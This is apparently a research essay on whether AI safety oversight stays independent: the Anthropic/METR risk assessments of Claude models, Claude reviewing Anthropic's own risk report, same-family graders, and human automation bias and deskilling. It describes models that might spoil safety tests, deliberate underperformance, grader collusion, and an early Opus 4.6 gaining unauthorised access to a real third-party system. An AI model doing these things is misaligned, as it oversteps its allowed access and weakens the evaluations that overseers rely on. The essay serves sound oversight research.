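If an untouched assessment would catch dangerous goals 80% of the time, and a model with such goals would spoil it half the time, the chance of catching them falls to 40%. An all-clear is still some evidence of safety, but the remaining risk is three times as high because the chance of missing dangerous goals rises from 20% to 60%. The assessment is as uninformative as Roxanne's test only in the last row.

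METR's review suggests that Anthropic's assessment was somewhere in between. METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether it would have found them if they existed. Its main reason was that models may recognise that a test scenario is artificial and behave differently, a problem unrelated to who debugged the tests. METR also listed examples, from its own tests and other researchers' work, of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

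Anthropic's other reason is that its training practices rarely produce dangerous goals. This avoids circular reasoning only if the evidence for it comes from somewhere other than the model being checked. Part of that evidence was the similarity between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR accepted the general claim but thought the two models might differ too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

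METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence is valuable here because it didn't depend on tests that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) discovered an incident missing from the records. An early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system in January, before the system card came out. The discovery shows that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed in the company's transcripts for about seven months, though one such incident doesn't prove that a model has coherent dangerous goals.

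Both of Anthropic's reasons concern only the model's goals, so they also don't cover honest mistakes. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 200 times in a test. It succeeds 60 times and fails 100 times, and a software bug crashes the other 40 attempts. When asked for a quick fix, the model writes code that counts every crash as a failure, which gives a success rate of 30%. If the crashes mostly affected long attempts that were going well, and 30 of the 40 would have succeeded, the true rate is 45%. An engineer with a deadline might accept the fix, and a company with a 40% limit would then wrongly conclude that the model was below it.

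Errors in evaluations are common enough for this to be a practical concern. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological problems. In response, METR slightly raised its estimate of the chance that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

### Claude's review of the report about Claude

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, includes a review by Claude of its assessment of misalignment risk (section 2.20). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It then asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

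Claude began by stating its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It described the section as candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
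- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the company's risk rating from "very low" to "low", which it eventually did. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

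The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise. Anthropic's staff can verify the leak from their own records, and the company admitted it against its own interest. The leak also matters for the rest of the assessment, since a model that has seen a test during training may pass it without being safe. Mowshowitz raised a related worry that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on the measurement.

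Nobody outside the company can verify "largely faithful" in the same way. That verdict covers everything the model might have found in a large company's records, but it can have examined only part of them in 24 minutes. The verdict's value depends on how often the same model would approve a draft that left out something important. Anthropic could find out by removing any mention of a known problem from a draft and asking the model to review it again. METR had already recommended in March that the company test several of its AI-run review processes by trying to defeat them.

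Like a human reviewer's disclosure, Claude's disclosure of its conflict of interest lets readers allow for possible favouritism. But if Mythos 5 and the models it was assessing have learned the same false assumption, Mythos 5 doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

Claude's task was to compare the draft with what the company knew, so its review also should not be read as agreement that the risk was low. A report can describe the evidence accurately and still conclude too much from it. After reviewing part of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

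Mowshowitz had a similar reaction to the August report. He had expected stronger arguments that misalignment risk was low, so the report made him modestly less confident, and he was inclined to call the risk "medium". His review and Claude's can both be right. Claude could see internal discussions that Mowshowitz couldn't, but Mowshowitz was free to question the report's reasoning as well as its reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the report, had not done so.

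In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and referred readers to the August report for the reason.

### Graders from the same family

Developers use AI for routine grading much more often than for reviewing whole reports. In one check on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search 1,000 random transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that Opus had refused to help or deliberately done badly. A researcher then read the transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 had scored as suspicious. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, said the researcher found no explicit case of deliberate underperformance, but acknowledged that the check could easily have missed a subtle one.

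Human review of this kind corrects the grader's false alarms but not its misses. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and the grader flags 12 of them along with 30 harmless ones. The researcher reads those 42 transcripts, dismisses the 30 false alarms and confirms the 12 real problems. The other eight are among the 958 transcripts that nobody reads. If the researcher also read 100 of those at random, they would have a 59% chance of finding at least one of the eight and learning that the grader had missed something.

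The same limit applies to larger searches. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about eleven months on the platforms where contractors help to train its models. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. No team of people could have read 133 million exchanges, so the realistic alternative was a cruder search. But if Sonnet 5 failed to recognise some kind of dangerous request, reading the transcripts it flagged would not have revealed that failure.

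Anthropic has tested whether Claude models favour their own family. It showed a Claude grader the same transcripts, labelled sometimes as Claude's and sometimes as another model's, and compared the scores. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed only a small bias towards themselves. Mowshowitz doesn't consider this decisive, because a grader might recognise Claude's writing whatever the label. If it then gave eight points under both labels to an answer that deserved seven, the measured bias would be zero.

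A test for favouritism also can't detect shared assumptions, like the one about adult doses in the earlier hospital example, because the grader would make the same mistake whoever wrote the answer.

METR therefore recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, and ideally have people verify their judgments. Its example was the scan for training tasks likely to reward a model for seeking power. METR hoped that using several models would reduce the risks of collusion and of a single system missing something important. Models from different companies share some errors, which limits the second benefit and makes human verification more important. In that scan, for instance, the model failed to process 4% of the tasks, and a basic human review gave METR some reassurance about them.

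Outside evaluators also have reason to automate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz thinks is enough only for limited automated tests. An evaluator who used a Claude model to work faster would make the outside test circular in the same way.

Outsiders can help even before they begin their own tests. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search its records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and the agents missed a group of relevant transcripts. Anthropic found that group, which included the January incident involving Opus 4.6, while assembling transcripts to send to METR.

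## How to measure whether an assisted judgment is still independent

When an official and an AI assistant reach the same verdict, the file doesn't show whether the official would have reached it alone. Asking the official is unreliable, because people often fail to notice an assistant's influence. Researchers instead vary the advice or the case and see whether the verdict changes. The simplest method measures how far one person moves toward a recommendation. More demanding methods compare the flaws reviewers miss when they have help with those they miss when they don't.

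### Weight of advice

In the simplest experiments, a person gives a numerical estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official expects a model to answer 2% of medical questions dangerously. The AI assistant estimates 10%, and the official settles on 6%. The official has moved four of the eight percentage points toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the official had ignored the advice and 1 if the official had adopted it.

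*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward advisers described as low quality, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward high-quality ones. AI advice seems to carry similar weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people making forecasts gave a weight of 0.38 to a company's AI, 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert.

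Averages like these can make people seem to blend the advice with their own view when they are really switching between strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains. Family doctors in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54, but they ignored it completely in 29% of responses.

A high weight is also not a fault in itself. Suppose two officials have an assistant that gives good advice half the time. One moves halfway toward every recommendation, while the other adopts all the good advice and ignores all the bad. Both have an average weight of 0.5, but only the second distinguishes good advice from bad.

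The formula also needs a first estimate, and an official who reads the assistant's figure before thinking about the case never makes one. Psychologists call the resulting pull toward a number seen first "anchoring". To measure it, they have to compare people who saw the number with others who didn't.

### Right and wrong answers assigned at random

Researchers can separate sensible reliance from blind reliance by randomizing when the advice is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation either way.

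The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments. It counts every puzzle where the chatbot was available, although participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of them.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
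| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They mean it to be broader than automation bias, which concerns particular errors. The accuracy figures fit that description, but they would look much the same if people had thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

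In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm.

The two rates still show that a follower's agreement gives someone else little evidence that an answer is right. If a follower agrees with 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio in Goldman's formula is about 1.16. Learning that the follower agreed with an answer then raises the probability that it is right from 50% to only 54%.

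Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Ghanem cites a similar result from Perry and colleagues' 2023 study, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Overseers usually work to a deadline, as did the participants in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people solved 33% without the chatbot. Those who used it at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

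People might learn over time which assistants to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others.

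When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to prefer the reliable model. This is a serious problem for oversight because an official who approves a system may not find out for years whether they were right.

Even with feedback, people were still vulnerable when they were unsure. In the first experiment (123 participants), each person's last conversation was about a question they had felt little confidence about. The model had been wrong four times in a row, yet it still persuaded 61% of them. They had noticed that it was often wrong, but thought honest error about as likely as deliberate deception, though it had been told to mislead them.

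Both teams used models that are now well behind the best, and made them err far more often than a good assistant would. Rarer errors might be harder to catch. In research by Parasuraman and Manzey that Ghanem cites, experts' vigilance fell when automation was consistently right and recovered when its reliability varied.

But people don't follow AI advice on every kind of decision. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, yet they made much the same donation decisions with advice from a model, a person or no one.

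### Assistants with opposed leanings

Many policy questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't label an assistant's advice right or wrong. They can randomly assign people to one of two assistants with opposite leanings. If the two groups start with the same views and the assistants move them in opposite directions, at least one group must have moved away from the best answer, whatever it is.

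Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. Whichever side the assistant favoured, it roughly doubled the odds that its users would argue for that side.

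The assistants also influenced users' answers to a survey afterwards. Of the people whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Most users didn't notice, and only 30% recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion.

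A shift of 0.22 standard deviations is small by convention, but it could matter in borderline cases. If officials' opinions of a system follow a bell curve and half of them would approve it, a shift of that size toward approval would raise the share to 59%. Adding more officials who use the same assistant wouldn't cancel the shift.

A follow-up in *Science Advances* extended the result to public policy. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. The first was about standardised testing in schools, and the second was about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In the first, biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none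 of the suggested words. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they began to write had a weaker effect.

Four of the follow-up's six authors had also worked on the 2023 study, so a result from a separate team is useful. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

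All of these experiments used assistants deliberately made strongly partisan, so the results show what an assistant can do but not what an ordinary one does. An agency could run the same test on its own staff with old files, giving half the staff an assistant instructed to favour approval and the other half one instructed to oppose it. The gap between the two groups' approval rates would show how far the assistant can move their verdicts.

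*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation for why people miss this influence, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the AI's suggestions took up much of the time writers would normally spend working out what they thought. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

### Whether warnings, expertise or incentives help

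Warnings have done little to reduce the influence of biased AI. In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers told some people that the suggestions were biased before they saw them and others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Fisher and colleagues similarly found that people who recognised their chatbot's bias were no less affected by it, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but these findings suggest that awareness may offer little protection.

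There is less evidence about expertise. The family doctors gave more weight to advice than people in most such studies do, which suggests that professional training doesn't automatically make people resist a machine. Their reliance on it may have been sensible, because the algorithm was based on medical evidence. Shaw and Nave's first experiment measured reasoning and trust in AI, neither of which is the same as knowing the subject. People who did better on a test of reasoning were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to.

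Incentives helped when they came with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. But the rewarded group still scored much lower when the chatbot was wrong (46%) than when they had no chatbot (64%). The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback was important, and agencies would find feedback harder to supply than money.

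Rewarding accuracy may also fail to keep reviewers willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. A confident wrong verdict may end the review, when writing "I can't tell" would have prompted someone else to look.

### Planted flaws

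Most overseers search documents, code or test results for problems rather than answering quiz questions, and nobody knows in advance how many problems there are. An agency can still measure how well its reviewers do by planting some flaws itself and counting how many they find.

Ghanem's account of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge shows the advantage of planting flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the contest, tested AI systems on software with 63 planted vulnerabilities, and they found 54 (86%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but we can't calculate a success rate for these because no one knows how many the software contained.

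Planted flaws can also show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Ghanem recommends tracking how many flaws reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often they override the machine with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. But overrides count in a reviewer's favour only if the reviewer is overriding planted flaws.

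The method's usefulness depends on which flaws an agency plants. If they are textbook mistakes, reviewers may find all of them and still overlook the unusual mistakes that the overseen system makes. Developers who learned what the planted flaws were could also train a system or an assistant on them, so Ghanem advises agencies to keep the flaws confidential and replace them regularly.

### The coincident-failure ratio

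Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides a reviewer's miss rate on the overseen system's own flaws by the same reviewer's miss rate on flaws from unrelated sources. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's failures are independent of the system's. A ratio above 1 means the reviewer is more likely to miss this system's flaws than unrelated ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is less likely to miss them.

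Suppose an agency tests its reviewers on 100 flaws of each kind without an assistant, then on 100 new, equally difficult flaws of each kind with an assistant.

| Reviewers | Unrelated flaws missed | System's own flaws missed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | 40 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 1.1 |
| Assisted | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 1.8 |

With the assistant, the reviewers miss fewer flaws of both kinds but are less independent. The assistant halves their misses on unrelated flaws but cuts their misses on the system's own flaws by only 18%. An agency that had planted only unrelated flaws would believe that its assisted reviewers miss 20% of problems, when they miss 36% of the system's own flaws, which are the ones that matter.

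Studies should always report the miss rates alongside the ratio, because the ratio doesn't show how many flaws a reviewer misses overall. A reviewer who misses 90 flaws of each kind is nearly useless but has a perfect ratio of 1. An excellent reviewer who misses only three of the system's own flaws and one unrelated flaw has a worse ratio of 3.

If false alarms and costs are equal and the agency can afford only one reviewer, it should choose an assisted one, because 36 misses are better than 44. The ratio matters more when the agency adds a second reviewer. Another person with the same assistant might miss nearly all of the same 36 flaws. An unassisted reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's would miss about 16 of them (44% of 36). The real figure would probably be higher, since some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

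The assistant's effect is the rise in the ratio from 1.1 unassisted to 1.8 assisted. The unassisted ratio is needed as a baseline because the system's own flaws may be harder to spot than the unrelated ones, which would push the ratio above 1 even for someone who had never used AI.

Measuring that rise requires a large sample of flaws. If the four results in the table come from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 for the assisted ratio and from about 0.8 to 1.5 for the unassisted ratio. The difference between the ratios is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it would be with 200 flaws in each sample and the same miss rates. Ghanem also wants a separate ratio for each type of flaw and a new measurement whenever a model changes, which multiplies the work.

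A test built from the system's own flaws is also limited to flaws that somebody has already found. If people found most of those with AI help, the test will leave out the flaws that AI tends to miss, and the ratio will look better than it should.

Ghanem predicts that a reviewer's ratio will be higher if they see the machine's verdict before recording their own than if they see it afterwards. Research on programmers and on people who use AI to make decisions supports this hypothesis only indirectly. None of the experiments described here measured the ratio in people whose job is to oversee AI. Many of their participants were students or online volunteers, and solving puzzles or writing short essays is very different from reviewing a 400-page safety report.

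### Influence that is hard to measure

An official's agreement with correct answers reveals little about independence. If the assistant is right about 95% of files, the agency can use only 50 in every 1,000 to check whether the official would accept the assistant's mistakes, and it has to know which 50 they are. Experimenters therefore include many wrong answers, even though doing so makes their assistants unrealistic.

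Measurement can miss the influence of omissions. In the earlier hospital example, the assistant never mentioned the crucial appendix, so the official's estimate of the risk to children wouldn't have moved, and the weight of advice would have shown no influence. Ji (2026) makes a related philosophical argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can shape a decision before anyone makes it, by affecting which options seem realistic or come to mind.

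The agency can use planted flaws to detect this kind of influence if it puts them in the right place. For example, it could hide a serious gap in an appendix, then give some officials the full report with an assistant and others the full report alone. Both groups would have the same amount of time. If the officials with the assistant missed the gap more often, the assistant would be the likely cause.

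On policy questions, giving officials assistants with opposed leanings can show whether the assistants influence their verdicts, but not which verdicts are better. If an agency uses two commercial products instead, similar verdicts wouldn't show that the products have no influence, because both might lean the same way. Only a comparison with unassisted officials could reveal that.

Comparing a person's answers before and after they see the AI's can miss influence from earlier use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people labelled groups of 12 faces as mostly happy or mostly sad, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed. In the study, working with the AI also increased people's own bias, so their first answer to a new question may already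 be partly influenced by the AI.

The measured weight of advice can be too low if earlier use of an assistant has already shifted a person's starting estimate. Suppose an official would once have put a risk at 20%, but after months with an assistant now starts at 40%. If the assistant's estimate is 60% and the official settles on 50%, the measured weight is 10/20, or 0.5. Counted from the original 20%, it is 30/40, or 0.75.

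Such influence does not always last or make people think alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote their own advice about it. They reused the model's words and ideas, but their advice did not become detectably more alike, and the change in their values was temporary. An official who has used an assistant every day for two years is a different case. To find out what that official would have concluded without it, an agency would need a similar official who had never relied on one.

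## Loss of unassisted skill among people who check AI

An agency that wants an unassisted judgment needs officials who can still make one. If they can't, their verdict without an AI assistant will be independent but unreliable.

Suppose years of using their shared assistant reduce the unaided accuracy of each overseer on the panel of eleven from 70% to 60%, and nothing else changes. The panel's accuracy without AI falls from 92% to 75%, but its accuracy with the assistant falls only from 81% to 80%. The agency would then be correct to keep the assistant, although the panel needs it only because using it weakened the overseers' own skill.

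### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

Officials might judge badly without AI for three reasons, which call for different responses:

- Deskilling: they could once do the work unaided and no longer can. Practice may bring the skill back.
- Never-skilling: they relied on AI from the start and never learned. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports the term from medical education. Here there is no old skill to revive, and an agency may not notice the gap until the colleagues who trained without AI retire.
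- Disuse: they still have the skill but don't apply it, because they give up sooner or look less carefully. A good reason to try might be enough to fix this.

A single bad test result can't tell an agency which of the three it is dealing with.

### Bainbridge's argument about automated plants

The classic argument for deskilling is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work while a person watches it and takes over if it fails. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

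1. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one.
2. Knowledge of the process also fades. People build it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice.
3. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.
4. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, but later generations won't have that experience.
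5. Automation therefore leaves the hardest part of the job to people with less and less practice at it.

Bainbridge thinks that merely watching is no easier. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator, who can't check its decisions as fast as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

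The claim that people who stop doing a task get worse at judging it carries over to AI oversight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The article says that in many cases overseers could no longer do the job without AI, but it offers no measurements of overseers. Other parts of the argument don't carry over, because a regulator doesn't finish a model's work when the model fails and usually has days or weeks to reach a verdict. The difficulty of checking a machine that is better than you is separate from skill loss, since an official with every skill intact would face it too.

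### How approving an agent's work might wear down the approver

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to keep approving its steps, and after a while they stop paying close attention. The agent also does the work that used to make them look for evidence and consider alternatives. As they lose practice, they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

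Some of this is fatigue, which may pass by the next morning, while a lost skill won't return overnight. Mitchell and colleagues treat both fatigue and loss of skill as degradation, but their evidence of "approval fatigue" shouldn't count as evidence that people have lost a skill.

Their most original point is that careless approval can affect how models are trained. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, which can include users' approvals. If overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely.

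Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, ten of them seriously flawed. An alert overseer approves the 90 sound plans and two of the flawed ones, while a worn-out overseer approves the same 90 and eight of the flawed ones. A developer who counts approvals as successes would then reward the model for eight seriously flawed plans instead of two, even if nobody intended it.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their paper contains no new data. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of quality, which a developer could do to interrupt the loop. The loop depends on overseers getting worse, and the evidence for that comes mostly from people who don't oversee AI.

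### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI for spotting adenomas, and from then on they used it only on some days.

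The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and a clear drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long examinations took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,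 notes the missing examination times and probable remaining differences between the two groups of patients. Budzyń and colleagues add that the centres with the best detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which might partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell.

Another figure from the study makes deskilling look less likely to be the whole explanation. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference is not statistically significant. The doctors may have become worse even with help, but a change that affected every examination, such as different patients or less time, would explain the figure at least as well.

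It would also be surprising for doctors with 28 years of experience to lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time, although they use the point to rule out causes other than AI. Their own explanation amounts to disuse, because they say that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

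A longer study found no decline in detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had been good at detection before the AI arrived did especially well without it. This study was observational too, and it excluded examinations by novices.

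The two studies do not settle whether experienced endoscopists lose skill when they use AI. In both, the centres still did about half of their examinations without AI after introducing it, so the doctors probably kept in practice, unlike an official who uses an AI assistant for every file.

### Pilots and manual flying

Airlines have used automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, but only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside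 Science that well-learned hand-eye skills last, like riding a bike, while cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without computer guidance. How often their minds wandered while the automation was on was related to how well they did on the cognitive tasks. This suggests that people who actively follow what a machine is doing may keep their skills, which is hopeful for oversight. But the study tested only 16 pilots, once each, so it can't show that anyone's skills declined or that mind-wandering was the cause.

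Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure decline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly lasted, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

Hand-eye skills need some practice too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience. Pilots may also fail to notice their own decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but on every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. An agency therefore shouldn't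 rely on asking its officials whether they could manage without the assistant.

### People learning with and without AI

The evidence on never-skilling is stronger because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

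The biggest gap was on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the better learners may simply have preferred to ask questions. The session lasted about an hour, and nobody tested the programmers again later.

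*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people worked on fractions with or without GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the next three problems, compared with 77% for the rest. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the rest.

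The AI group had missed some practice and, at least in the reading experiment, was less willing to try, but 15 minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Participants in the fractions experiments were paid the same however many problems they solved, so an official who has to answer for a verdict might persist longer. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

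Some writers on deskilling, including Mitchell and colleagues, also cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. People using a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. A more basic limit is that less brain activity during assisted writing may only mean that the person is doing less of the work at that moment. It doesn't show that they have lost the ability to write unaided, let alone to find a flaw in a safety report.

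### Which lost skills matter

Having an AI do the work didn't teach people to check it in Shen and Tamkin's study. Debugging is a supervisory skill, and it is where the AI group did worst. This counts against the argument that skills will shift, with people getting better at supervising work they no longer do. Shen and Tamkin accept part of that argument, since they expect programmers to have less need to remember the exact wording of commands.

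A better reply is that some skills aren't worth keeping. Bainbridge says that if shutting down a plant is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically, so its operators don't need the skill to rescue it. If an agency's assistant goes offline, the agency can usually postpone its decision, so nobody needs to be able to summarise 400 pages overnight. But postponing works only when people notice the failure. When the assistant leaves out an appendix, as in the earlier hospital example, nobody knows there is a reason to wait. The skills most worth keeping are therefore the ones that would expose mistakes the assistant doesn't flag.

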